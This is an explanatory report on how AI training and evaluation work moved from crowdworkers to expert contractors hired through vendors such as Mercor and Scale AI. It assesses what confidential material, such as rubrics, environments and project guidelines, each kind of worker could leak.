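# From anonymous crowdworkers to credentialed experts in AI data work, and what the change does to the risk of leaks

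## What is AI data work, and what can leak from it?

AI data work is the paid human labour that goes into training and testing AI models. A company such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta (a "lab") first trains a language model to predict the next word across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions well. Much of the next stage relies on people, who compare answers, write their own, set exercises and draw up marking schemes. The lab uses this work to adjust the model or measure its performance.

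Until about 2023, most of this work went to crowdworkers, people who did small paid tasks on an open platform and whom the client usually knew only by an account number. Labs have since moved much of it to doctors, lawyers, scientists and software engineers, whom they choose for their degrees, licences or professional records. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that recruiters were advertising that rate for attorneys in October 2026. Both groups handle material that the labs want to keep secret, so the change in workforce also changes who could leak it. An expert has a reputation and perhaps a licence to lose, but also tends to see more of the material and may have another employer who would want it. No public study compares leak rates between the two workforces, so any answer has to start from what the work involves and who handles the files.

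### How people's work enters a model

In the simplest kind of data work, a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The lab can use many such choices to train a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, and then adjust its main model towards answers that the separate model scores highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Alternatively, a contractor writes the ideal answer in full and the lab trains the model to imitate it. Brendan Foody, who runs the data firm Mercor, described both as the staples of a crowdsourcing era that began in 2020, in a talk that the investment firm Sequoia Capital published as *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*.

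A choice between two answers gives very little information about why one was better, which is a problem when the answer is a long legal memo. A rubric gives more detail because it is a written list of criteria, often with points, for scoring an answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics directly as the reward in training, on questions in medicine and science. Language models wrote those rubrics from reference answers, because human-written rubrics were scarce and expensive. Foody thinks this doesn't work when the aim is to improve the strongest model available, because that model cannot reliably list the criteria for its own mistakes. It might get half of them right, which he argues is too noisy for training. Foody sells the human alternative, but his argument does explain why labs keep paying people for this work.

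Rubrics often come as part of a larger product, the reinforcement learning (RL) environment. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, gathered input from 18 people who build or buy these environments. An environment consists of the actions the model can take, such as running code or clicking buttons, and the setting where they take effect. Each task in it has an instruction and a grader. One of their examples is a copy of Airbnb's website in which the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for given dates. The model makes many attempts, the grader scores each one, and the lab updates the model to make successful strategies more likely. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the model has nothing to learn from, so the people who write tasks need to know roughly what the model can and cannot yet do.

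Building environments for professional work takes a lot of labour. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mercor built 33 of them with 256 experts from banking, consulting and law. Team members took roles such as partner or associate and spent five to ten days delivering a project, with one expert playing the customer. They emailed each other, did research and produced spreadsheets and slide decks. The resulting "worlds" held 166 files each on average. Experts then wrote tasks that a model could do only by using those files. For each task, they also wrote a rubric and a "gold output", a correct answer in the right format.

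Mercor made those 480 tasks to test models, but the same materials can also be used to train them. Training is the bigger market. An employee of one environment company told Barber and Denain that training accounted for perhaps ten to twenty times as many requests as testing.

### A lawyer's task, from prompt to score

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) published 1,100 tasks that 182 legal and financial professionals wrote for the data firm Scale AI. One of the legal tasks concerns a case in New Hampshire. A police officer searched a client's house without a warrant, and the client filmed the officer from the driveway on a smartphone. The officer arrested him, and he now faces a felony wiretapping charge because the video has sound. The prompt asks for the best strategy to defend against the charge before trial.

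The expert who wrote a prompt also wrote its rubric. Each criterion has to be a statement that a reader can mark true or false, and it carries a whole-number weight between −10 and +10, excluding zero. Among the criteria for the New Hampshire case are these:

| The answer… | Weight |
|---|---|
| cites *Glik v. Cunniffe* (2011) as the prevailing law in that federal circuit | +10 |
| argues for dismissal if the indictment does not plead a knowing mental state | +9 |
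| notes that New Hampshire's wiretapping statute differs from Massachusetts's | +5 |
| suggests putting the arguments to the prosecutor before filing a motion to dismiss | +3 |

The expert also assigned penalties, rating any mention of another case, *State v. Gerring*, as "detrimental", a band that runs from −4 to −7.

A judge model goes through the list and marks each criterion as met or not. The score is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of all the positive weights:

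score = (sum of weights met) ÷ (sum of positive weights)

Suppose the rubric contained only the four lines above and the penalty, and that the penalty was −5. An answer that cites *Glik*, notes the difference between the statutes and brings in *Gerring* would earn 10 + 5 − 5 = 10 points out of a possible 27, or 0.37. Without *Gerring* it would earn 15 out of 27, or 0.56. Real rubrics in the set have between 10 and 30 criteria. Once an expert has written one, software can apply it to any number of attempts, which is why a lab wants it and why a copy would be useful to somebody else.

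Several people see each file in such a task, even in a carefully run project with small assignments. In Scale AI's process, a second expert reviewed and edited the author's work, and another expert then judged whether each criterion was valid.

### Lab, vendor and contractor

Most expert contractors reach a lab through a data vendor, a firm that recruits and manages people to produce training or test data. The best known include Surge AI, Mercor, Turing, Scale AI and Handshake. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) gives valuations of $25 billion for Surge and $10 billion for Mercor. Foody said that experts worked 2.5 million hours through Mercor in a single quarter, and that some labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month.

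An order often begins when a lab finds that its model is poor at a subject such as chemistry and asks a vendor for chemists. The vendor turns the request into written instructions, hires the chemists, collects and reviews their tasks, and delivers them. It also tests the tasks. Foody described a routine in which Mercor runs ten attempts by the model that the customer wants to improve, scores them, and checks that the scores make sense. A vendor that does this has a record of where the customer's model fails.

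The files are therefore spread unevenly along the chain:

| Who | What they normally hold |
|---|---|
| Lab | The model itself, training methods and results, plans for what to improve next, all the data it has bought |
| Data vendor | The lab's specifications, every task and rubric in the project, model attempts and scores, contractors' personal records, and often similar files for other labs |
| Contractor | Instructions for one project, the tasks they write or review, the model's answers to those tasks |

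Contractors often do not know which lab they are working for, because vendors commonly give projects code names and refer only to "the client". The vendor does know, and it may work for several rival labs. WIRED's report *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026) described Mercor as one of a few firms that OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs rely on. Mercor also hopes to take on Chinese developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

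Vendors can keep one customer's work separate from another's. Mercor sells some ready-made datasets to many buyers, but for custom work it sets up teams that each serve only one customer. Two founders of environment companies independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs roughly four to five times as much as a shared one. Part of that premium must repay the vendor for the sales it gives up, but it also suggests that labs will pay a lot for material their rivals lack. Some labs now build more environments in-house, partly to keep their training priorities confidential, according to Barber and Denain.

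### What counts as a leak

In this report, a leak occurs when a lab's confidential material reaches people who aren't entitled to it, whether deliberately or by accident. The material doesn't have to become public. If an engineer at a rival lab reads a confidential rubric in private, the rubric has leaked. By this definition, Scale AI leaked nothing when it published PRBench, and a vendor leaks nothing when it sells a shared dataset to two labs under contract. Experts can also reveal other people's secrets to a lab. Foody described lawyers from top firms basing a scenario on a real project from their practice, which could harm a law firm's client but isn't a leak from the lab.

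Material can get out by three routes:

- A contractor discloses it on purpose, for instance by selling rubrics to a competitor or sending screenshots to a journalist.
- A contractor or vendor is careless. Someone pastes a confidential prompt into another company's chatbot to get help with it, or leaves a project document open to anyone who has the link.
- An outsider steals it from the vendor. In March 2026 hackers planted a poisoned version of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source software library, and breached Mercor through it. The theft may have exposed labs' training methods as well as personal data, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), and Meta suspended its work with the firm.

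These routes to a leak can overlap, since an employee's carelessness can make theft possible. They are still worth separating because the choice between crowdworkers and experts affects each one differently. The choice matters a great deal for deliberate disclosure, where motive and fear of discovery count, and probably matters somewhat for carelessness. It should have little effect on whether hackers get into a vendor's servers, but it does affect what they find there.

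### What there is to take

Project instructions are the most widely shared files because everyone on a project needs them. A competitor who reads them learns what behaviour the lab wants and what it counts as a mistake. Prompts show which problems the lab thinks its model should practise, and a large enough set shows where the model is weak.

Rubrics and complete environments are more directly useful, since another developer can train on them. According to Foody, Mercor trained GLM 4.7, an open model from China, on a modest set of 1,800 tasks like those in APEX-Agents, using about $500,000 of computing. Its score on corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. Anyone who obtained such tasks illicitly would still have to pay for the computing, but many companies could afford that. A leak can also ruin a test, even if no rival uses the questions, because a model that has trained on them will score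 well whether or not it has the skill being tested. Akyürek and colleagues held back a private set of tasks to watch for this.

Model outputs can be sensitive too. Contributors to APEX-Agents tested their tasks on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and revised the tasks until they were hard enough. Those models were already public, but when a lab supplies an unreleased model, the same process gives contractors an early view of what it can do. Project plans can also leak, including which fields a lab is buying data in, how many tasks it wants and by when. The vendor's managers hold most of this information, though a contractor can infer some of it from the jobs on offer.

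Contractors do not normally have a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and would let someone else run it. They type into an interface and get text back, while the model stays on a server they do not control. Nearly all contractors, expert or not, therefore cannot leak the weights, which are the worst thing a lab could lose.

### Four quantities

How much a lab could lose through leaks by its data workers depends on how many of them have access, how likely each is to leak, how much each sees, and how valuable that material is to whoever receives it.

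The number of people with access has to include reviewers and vendor staff as well as task writers. The likelihood that any one of them will leak is the hardest of the four factors to observe, because most leakers don't disclose what they did. How much each person sees depends heavily on how the vendor divides the work. PRBench's 182 authors wrote about six tasks each on average, whereas someone on an APEX-Agents team spent days working on a whole simulated project.

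The value of leaked material depends on when it leaks as well as what it contains. Foody was willing to discuss Mercor's early work on "deep research" agents, which search the web and write reports, because it was a couple of years old and no longer very confidential. A rubric could be worth a good deal to a rival while no model has mastered the skill it covers, but it is worth little once every leading model has.

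The four quantities are not independent. If a hundred contractors hold the same instructions, the second one to leak them adds little to the harm done by the first. The quantities also describe leaks by individuals much better than theft from a vendor, where an intruder may take everyone's files at once.

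## How and why did the work move from crowds to experts?

### The crowd in 2023

*Behind the AI boom, an army of workers in ‘digital sweatshops’* (Tan and Cabato, 2023) described the crowd model at Remotasks, a platform that Scale AI owned. Remotasks advertised a workforce of more than 240,000 people, and former employees put the number in the Philippines at 10,000 or more. Workers separated pedestrians from palm trees in driving videos, labelled pictures and edited text for language models. Many worked at home or in internet cafes, and about 900 worked in shifts in one narrow five-storey building.

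Remotasks paid by the task. Finished work went through several rounds of review, and a worker whose task failed might have to redo it or accept as little as 2% of the original price. One woman spent four hours on a $2 task and received 30 cents. Tan and Cabato interviewed 36 current and former workers, 34 of whom described late, reduced or missing payments. Scale AI responded that delays were very rare. Workers also said the platform shut the accounts of people who complained, sometimes while it still owed them money.

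Labs protected their secrets mainly by telling workers little about what they were working on. The journalist Josh Dzieza, who interviewed dozens of annotators and tried the work himself, described the practice in All Things Considered's *Behind the secretive work of the many, many humans* (2023). Vendors used code names and told workers not to discuss their jobs, even with co-workers. One man in Nairobi spent 36 hours labelling elbows and knees in photographs without knowing why. But the labs needed so many people that Dzieza thought it was "quite difficult to police leaks".

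Vendors such as Surge AI and Remotasks screened workers with qualification exams and managed them with automated systems, according to *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*. Such exams show whether someone can do a task but reveal very little about who they are.

The move towards specialists had begun by June 2023. Dzieza said that month that chatbot developers wanted people with fluent English and particular specialties, so a lot of the work was going to the United States, and that some of these workers earned $30 an hour or more. Scale AI also wanted more American contractors, to handle sensitive military data. Mercor started in San Francisco in 2023.

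### When the model outscores the rater

Choosing the better of two answers requires knowing enough to judge them. Most literate adults can judge a polite email, but most can't judge an answer about reaction mechanisms in organic chemistry, and they may well prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one. A lab that trains its model on those choices then rewards it for sounding right even when it is wrong.

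GPQA, a test released in November 2023, gives a sense of the size of this problem. Specialists wrote its 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry to be hard to answer with a search engine. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the results. Experts who held or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting questions they later recognised as flawed. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, even though they averaged more than half an hour per question and could use the web freely.

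Guessing alone would give 25%. Suppose that each person either knows an answer or picks at random. Then:

share known = (score − 0.25) ÷ 0.75

On this assumption, the skilled outsiders knew about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%. The gap on everyday professional questions is surely smaller, because the GPQA writers were trying to write questions that outsiders would get wrong. But the outsiders were also much better equipped than an average crowdworker and had far more time than piece rates normally allow.

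OpenAI reports that GPT-4 scored 39% when the test was released, so a public model was already doing slightly better than skilled people with a search engine. The comparison is inexact because *Sanity Checks* attributes the 39% to a harder subset of 198 questions. But that subset keeps only questions that most outsiders got wrong, so the mismatch probably favors the humans.

GPQA is now mainly of historical interest, since models outscore the PhDs as well. GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists a top score of 95.45% on the harder subset, which the firm has stopped running on new models.

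For questions with a single right answer, software can compare an answer with a key, which removed some of the need for human judges. But somebody still has to write the question and make sure that the key is correct. *SuperGPQA* (2025), a much larger test that covers 285 graduate disciplines, found crowd annotators "not capable" of collecting credible sources for questions at this level, and allowed only experts to do it. Even some of the experts trusted exercise websites that turned out to have wrong answers, and the team spent a lot of time and money on corrections.

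### Work without an answer key

Most professional work has no answer key. There are many acceptable ways to advise a patient or defend a client, and many others that only look acceptable to an outsider. In the New Hampshire wiretapping task, for example, a lay reader could check whether an answer was clear and polite, but would have no reason to look for the difference between two states' statutes. Someone has to know that the difference matters before it can go into a rubric.

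OpenAI applied this approach to medicine in May 2025 with a test called HealthBench. The company worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries on 5,000 realistic conversations covering 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The doctors wrote 48,562 scoring criteria, as TechRound reported, or about ten per conversation. A model based on GPT-4.1 applies them.

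*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that leading models doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year, but that their worst-case performance was about a third lower. They were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. A patient may find an answer reassuring without noticing that it skipped the first question a doctor would ask, so public ratings would be a poor way to find such failures.

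Some HealthBench contributors are publicly identifiable, whereas a client of the crowdwork platform Remotasks would have had at most an account number for each worker. In January 2026, a Becker's article, *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI*, listed physicians from the project by name and hospital, including staff of Mass General Brigham and Stanford Medicine.

OpenAI went well beyond medicine later that year. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, each based on something a professional had produced at work. Contributors had at least four years of experience and averaged 14. Each had to pass a video interview, background check, training course and quiz. Tasks took a professional about seven hours on average and came with up to 38 reference files. At least three people, and five on average, reviewed each task.

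Grading was expensive too. OpenAI ran each model three times on each of the 220 tasks it published, and had three professionals grade each result against human work. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, and Patwardhan and colleagues report that a comparison took more than an hour on average. If graders made each comparison separately, one model would need roughly 2,000 hours of grading. At $86 an hour, the average rate that Mercor advertises, that would cost about $170,000.

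Reinforcement learning needs scores for so many attempts that no lab could pay professionals to read them all. Paying them to write reusable rubrics is much cheaper, although professionals won't always agree on what belongs in a rubric. On GDPval, two human graders agreed only 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with humans 66% of the time.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) offers more recent evidence on whether a strong model can write the rubric itself, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*, or would miss too much, as Foody says. Its researchers built an AI judge, with guidance from experts, to rate the sources a model cites. They then asked two AI agents, Codex and Claude, to write their own rubrics for the same job from a short description and some unlabelled examples. The table shows how closely each judge matched the experts. On both measures, 1 means perfect agreement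 and about 0 means no agreement beyond chance.

| Judge | Ranking sources (correlation) | Spotting bad sources (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-guided | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Codex alone | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Claude alone | 0.27 | 0.03 |

The expert-guided judge ran on Claude Code, so a difference in the underlying model is unlikely to explain the gap between the first and last rows. The researchers call the comparison preliminary, and it covers only one task. The agents also had no expert ratings to learn from, and a few dozen might have helped them a good deal. The comparison still supports Foody's view, at least for now.

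### xAI switches to specialists

xAI, the Elon Musk company that trains the chatbot Grok, made the change more abruptly than most. On the evening of 12 September 2025 it told at least 500 "generalist AI tutors" that it no longer needed them. They lost access to company systems at once (Outlook Business, *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off at Least 500 Staff*) but would be paid until their contracts ended on 30 November (Engadget, *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*). The next morning xAI announced that it would "immediately surge" its team of specialist tutors tenfold, in fields such as science, finance and medicine.

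The figure of 500 looks sound. The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025) reports that the team's Slack channel shrank from more than 1,500 members on Friday afternoon to just over 1,000 by evening, so xAI cut about a third of the team. But these accounts all draw on the same Business Insider reporting and shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

There is much less evidence for the tenfold increase. xAI did keep recruiting, and Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026) reported that it was advertising for traders, portfolio managers and credit analysts in March. By early June it had paused hiring of specialists, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). A few days later, Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) described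 a human data team that included "hundreds of experts". If that means fewer than a thousand, a tenfold rise would mean xAI had started with fewer than a hundred specialists.

xAI also had a loose idea of what a specialist was. The tests it used to sort its tutors ranged from science, finance and medicine to one for shitposters and doomscrollers, as Outlook Business reported. And it is an unusual case because it recruits tutors itself, whereas its rivals get most of theirs through vendors.

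### The vendors' growth

By November 2025, five months after Meta bought a large stake in Scale AI, the vendors had become a recognisable market. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reported that Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing presented themselves as something like Uber for AI-training talent. Advisor Perspectives puts Turing's valuation at $2.2 billion, well below those of Surge and Mercor.

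Mercor's growth is the easiest to follow because it has released the most figures. Foody's *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) dates the company's infrastructure for training models on real professional work to the previous two years, starting around the end of 2024. Mercor was valued at $10 billion in October 2025. In July 2026, Foody announced that annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had passed $2 billion, double the level of four months earlier, according to CFi.CN's *Mercor估值飙至200亿美元 AI收入四个月翻倍* (2026). In November 2026, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion.

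Sales therefore doubled in roughly the four months after hackers breached Mercor. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, noted that Mercor lost its work for Meta because of the breach, so other customers must have more than made up for the loss. Foody writes that large ordinary companies now buy the same services, so not all of that money comes from labs.

Contractors' pay varies enormously. Angelo (2026), in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’*, collected Mercor's rates in January 2026. The table sets them beside other reported figures:

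| Date | Work | Hourly pay | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Chatbot training, Nairobi | About $3 | All Things Considered |
| 2023 | Rating chatbot answers, US | $30 or more | All Things Considered |
| January 2026 | Bilingual work, Mercor | From $10 | Angelo |
| January 2026 | Average, Mercor | $86 | Angelo |
| January 2026 | Finance, Mercor | Up to $150 | Angelo |
| October 2026 | Attorneys | $400 | PYMNTS |
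| 2026 | Highest rate in the trade | $1,000 | Advisor Perspectives |

The $1,000 rate can't be common, since the average at Mercor is $86. Mercor's lowest advertised rate is a third of what some American generalists earned in 2023. If good pay keeps contractors loyal, that would apply to some of this workforce much more than to the rest.

### Who counts as an expert?

Vendors use the word "expert" freely. Mercor's listings have included investment bankers, astronomers, sports journalists and football commentators, and its contractors include cooks and osteopaths. Katie Williams, whose background is in news and social-media marketing, spent about six months at Mercor transcribing what happened in videos and rating model-generated clips. Peter Valdes-Dapena, a car journalist who lost his job in 2024, now critiques AI-written articles, according to Futurism. Their experience may be useful for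 these jobs, but captioning a video is close to what crowdworkers did in 2023.

beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy* carries an extract from a magazine investigation that opens with a former content marketer. She answered a LinkedIn post for copywriting work from $45 an hour, although it looked to her like a scam. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) gives a similar picture of the better-paid end of the trade in October 2026, where people with full-time jobs take the work on as a sideline and recent graduates do it because they can't find anything else.

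Entry can also be easy. Angelo describes an application form and an interview with an AI system, which Mercor's staff then review. This screening is much lighter than what OpenAI required for GDPval. Some applicants claim credentials they don't have. In practice, an "expert contractor" is someone a vendor has hired under a name and a claimed background, which might be 14 years in cardiology or a few years in marketing.

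Some firms also do both kinds of work. Surge AI was among the companies using software to manage gig workers in 2023, and Scale AI, which ran Remotasks, later commissioned PRBench. Generalist work has continued alongside expert work, and a lab that buys from an "expert" vendor may get some of both.

### A large workforce for the hours it works

Dzieza blamed the number of workers for the difficulty of policing leaks in 2023, and the number is still large. Mercor told Angelo that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, about 80% of them in the United States. In November 2026, Foody claimed that Mercor's network had more than five million experts. Most of them cannot have done much paid work for Mercor, because even its entire $2 billion in annualised revenue would come to only $400 each. The 240,000 taskers that Remotasks advertised may also have included many idle accounts, so neither total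 is a good count of the people with access to confidential files.

The figure of 30,000 contractors is a better guide. Foody says experts worked 2.5 million hours in one quarter. At $86 an hour, those hours would cost about $2.4 million a day, which fits the roughly $2 million a day that Mercor said it was paying out. Yet 2.5 million hours is full-time work for only about 4,800 people. Spread over 30,000 contractors, it comes to between six and seven hours a week each.

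This estimate is rough because some of the 30,000 will have left before the quarter began and others will have joined after it ended. Angelo found that some contractors work 40 hours a week or more, which leaves even fewer hours for everyone else. Mercor evidently divides its work, and access to confidential files, among several times as many people as the hours would require.

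## What do expert contractors see that crowdworkers did not?

How much a contractor learns depends on the job. Someone who picks the better of two chatbot replies reads about a page at a time, while someone who writes a professional task may see the project's guidelines, source files, a model's failed attempts and reviewers' comments on what the client wants.

### Picking the better reply

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an openly released model, describes the rating job. An annotator wrote a prompt, received a reply from each of two variants of the model with different settings for randomness, and chose one using Meta's criteria. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators working through Scale AI chose among seven degrees of preference and justified their choice. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that a rating takes between ten seconds and five minutes, and that its team of fewer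 than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 ratings a week.

At that pace, each person compares more than a hundred pairs of replies a week and gets to know the model's habits, possibly before its release. They also learn from the criteria what the lab counts as a good reply. It's much harder to learn where the model is weak, because one bad reply could be due to chance.

In 2023, labs worried that annotation revealed too much about systems in development, according to Josh Dzieza's reporting (quoted in Gruber, 2023). But the work was split into such small pieces that annotators had little to tell.

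### Writing a task that the model fails

Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), a report for The Verge and New York Magazine, describes the newer kind of job. The former content marketer who had suspected a scam joined a Mercor project where hundreds of people wrote prompts, ideal replies and scoring checklists. Each task took several hours. Some projects accept only "stumpers", requests that make the model fail.

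The details vary, but a full task goes roughly like this:

1. The expert reads the guidelines and passes a test on them.
2. They collect or invent source files and write a request that depends on those files.
3. They write the ideal answer and a rubric.
4. They run the request through one or more models and see what goes wrong. If nothing does, they make the task harder.
5. Reviewers comment, and the expert revises.

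*ProfBench* (2025) gives figures for a similar process that used no source files. One expert wrote the prompt and 15 to 60 criteria, then scored replies from three leading models, which took 10 to 20 hours per task. Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement. Such comments show the expert where their idea of good work differs from the client's.

The table compares what the two workers could reasonably infer.

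| | Rater | Task writer |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | Which qualities the lab wants in a reply | Which professional jobs the lab wants the model to do, and to what standard |
| Methods | That the lab trains on comparisons | How the lab breaks up a job, what it rewards and what it penalises |
| Weak points | Some bad replies, with little idea of how common they are | Which kinds of request defeat the model, and sometimes how often |

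The biggest difference is in the last row, and it follows from how labs choose training tasks. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted the model to succeed on a task at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One said a lab might drop a task once the success rate reached about 70%. A folder of accepted tasks therefore shows roughly the limits of the model's ability.

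Experts can also see how that limit changes over time. A linguist in Dzieza's report had been submitting three or four rubrics a week, but by late 2025 he was lucky to manage one because the model kept finding the right papers. His colleagues had the same trouble, and the project ended.

Contractors can also learn from pauses, though these are harder to interpret. Dzieza explains that a lab often takes one batch of data, stops the project while it checks the effect on its model, and then changes what data it orders. If a chemistry project resumes with only organic chemists, they know that the lab has narrowed its interest. They can't tell whether the model has mastered the rest of chemistry or the other data didn't help.

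### Files, meetings and crowded channels

Tasks have grown longer and need more documents. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) includes 83 new professional tasks with a median of six reference files and an estimated four hours of expert work. GDPval's public tasks had medians of one file and 2.34 hours. Foody said in the Sequoia Capital talk that some of Mercor's tasks take people up to a month.

The guidelines often apply to many tasks. In *LexRubric* (2026), legal experts agreed on common scoring standards before writing rubrics for individual questions. In *FinEvo-Bench* (2026), a finance test, each group of six tasks shares one 100-point rubric. Someone who has worked on one task in such a project knows a good deal about how the others are scored.

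Simulated companies like those in APEX-Agents give contractors the most context. Dzieza reports that a team may produce a hundred or more documents for one invented business problem, such as a mining company deciding whether to go into data centres. A second team then uses the documents to write tasks that a model fails.

A team's name alone could let a rival estimate how heavily a lab is investing in consulting. Dzieza mentions a team called "Management Consulting World No. 133". If the numbers run in order from one, the lab had ordered at least 133 simulated consulting projects, or "worlds", with more than 13,000 documents in total. Mercor used about eight experts per world for APEX-Agents. At that rate, 133 worlds would need about a thousand consultants, or fewer if some worked on several.

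Contractors also see each other's discussions, which annotators in 2023 weren't supposed to have. The content marketer's Slack channel had hundreds of members. A writer for The Spinoff started in channels with hundreds of confused newcomers before moving to a squad of about 30. Questions about difficult cases and managers' answers probably reveal more about a client's preferences than the written guidelines do.

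The largest channel in Dzieza's report was for work that had little to do with expertise. About 5,000 people belonged to a Mercor project for Meta that paid $21 an hour to find and tag Instagram videos. Mercor ended the project in November 2025 and invited the workers to do the same job for $16 an hour. The new workspace had only two channels, and members could no longer message each other directly. Vendors can evidently decide how much workers see of each other, whatever their qualifications.

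### Why one task is worth more than one rating

A single rating compares two particular replies, so it contributes very little on its own. HelpSteer2-Preference collected three to five ratings for each pair and averaged the three closest into one data point. Ratings also go out of date. Meta found that its model for predicting people's preferences could quickly lose accuracy as Llama 2 improved and its replies changed, so it had to keep collecting new ratings.

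A rubric, by contrast, can score answers from any model. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) ran other models in Mercor's published APEX-Agents worlds, using its own software, and scored the results with a judge adapted from Mercor's. A company with a stolen set could do much the same.

Labs reuse environments themselves. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of copies of websites, which it can use again for future models. The prices reflect this:

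| Item | Typical cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One rating of two replies | $0.10–$0.70 | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
| Legal question with answer and rubric, annotated by three experts | About $177 | *LexRubric* |
| Task for reinforcement learning | $200–$2,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Close copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |

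The first two rows are production costs and the others are market prices, which include the vendor's margin. In Foody's example of the cost behind such a price, ten hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour comes to $1,500. That would pay for between 2,000 and 15,000 ratings.

The gap per person is much smaller, because a rater produces far more items. If the quickest ratings are also the cheapest, an hour of rating produces about $8 to $36 worth of data, while an hour of work by Foody's expert produces $150 worth, roughly four to eighteen times as much. A contractor who copies only their own tasks takes fairly little. The larger danger is that contractors can also copy shared guidelines, a whole simulated company or other people's rubrics.

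How much a rival would save by stealing tasks depends on what it spends on computing. Foody mentioned $2,000 as a price per task for legal environments. At that price, the 1,800 tasks in Mercor's GLM 4.7 experiment would have cost $3.6 million, about seven times the $500,000 spent on computing. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, expected computing to cost much more. They assumed 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each (a token is a short piece of text), at $15 per million tokens:

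64 × 500,000 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $480 per task per training run

With five uses of each task, that comes to $2,400. By those figures, a thief who avoids paying $2,000 for a task saves less than half of the total cost. The figures come from people who sell expensive environments and were arguing that labs should buy better ones. I give more weight to the GLM figures because they come from an actual training run, although Foody also has something to sell.

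A rival also needs a model that can sometimes do the stolen tasks, or reinforcement learning won't work. A model that can't do them could still be trained to imitate the ideal answers, and one founder told Barber and Denain that labs further behind tend to prefer imitation. Some experts also write out every step they took to reach the answer, which makes their files even more useful for imitation.

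The cost of producing data is an imperfect guide to what a thief could charge for it. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* puts the reported asking price for Mercor's stolen data below what the company pays its contractors in a day. According to WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach*, it was unclear whether the exposed data would meaningfully help a competitor.

### What stays hidden

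A Mercor advertisement, *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, names the customer only as "a leading AI lab". Dzieza reports that contractors who find out which lab it is must not tell even their colleagues, and that some are so worried about breaking the rules that they invent new code names for projects that already have them.

This secrecy often fails. Members of the Instagram project knew it was for Meta. WIRED described another Mercor project, Chordus, as a Meta-specific project meant to teach models to check their answers against several internet sources. A contractor who knew the project's client and its aim would know one of Meta's training priorities. A journalist interviewed in the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* had also worked for Meta.

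Many contractors see only one project, and sometimes only one stage of it. For example, the people who build a simulated company may never see the tasks that others base on it. But some contractors change projects often. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler was hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026, according to Longreads. Someone in that position could compare what several clients want, though perhaps not in much depth. Kourabi and Patel say expert contracts typically last at least a quarter, which would give people more time to learn, but the content marketer's first project stopped two days after she joined.

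Contractors see almost nothing that happens after they deliver their work. They normally don't find out how the lab combines their tasks with other data, which training method it uses or how much the model improves. Even the founders of environment companies told Barber and Denain that they often didn't know how customers used their products. Contractors could therefore describe in some detail what a lab is buying and still know little about how it trains a model.

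### Can an expert guess the rest?

No study has tested whether experts learn more than lay workers from the same confidential files, so any answer is an inference. Experts probably do learn more when the material is technical. Specialists did far better than skilled outsiders on GPQA, and a person who can't tell that an answer is wrong can't learn much about the model from it. An expert may also notice what a set of tasks has in common. Twenty questions about partnership tax might look like general tax questions to most people, but a tax lawyer could see that they all depend on the same rule and guess that the model keeps getting it wrong.

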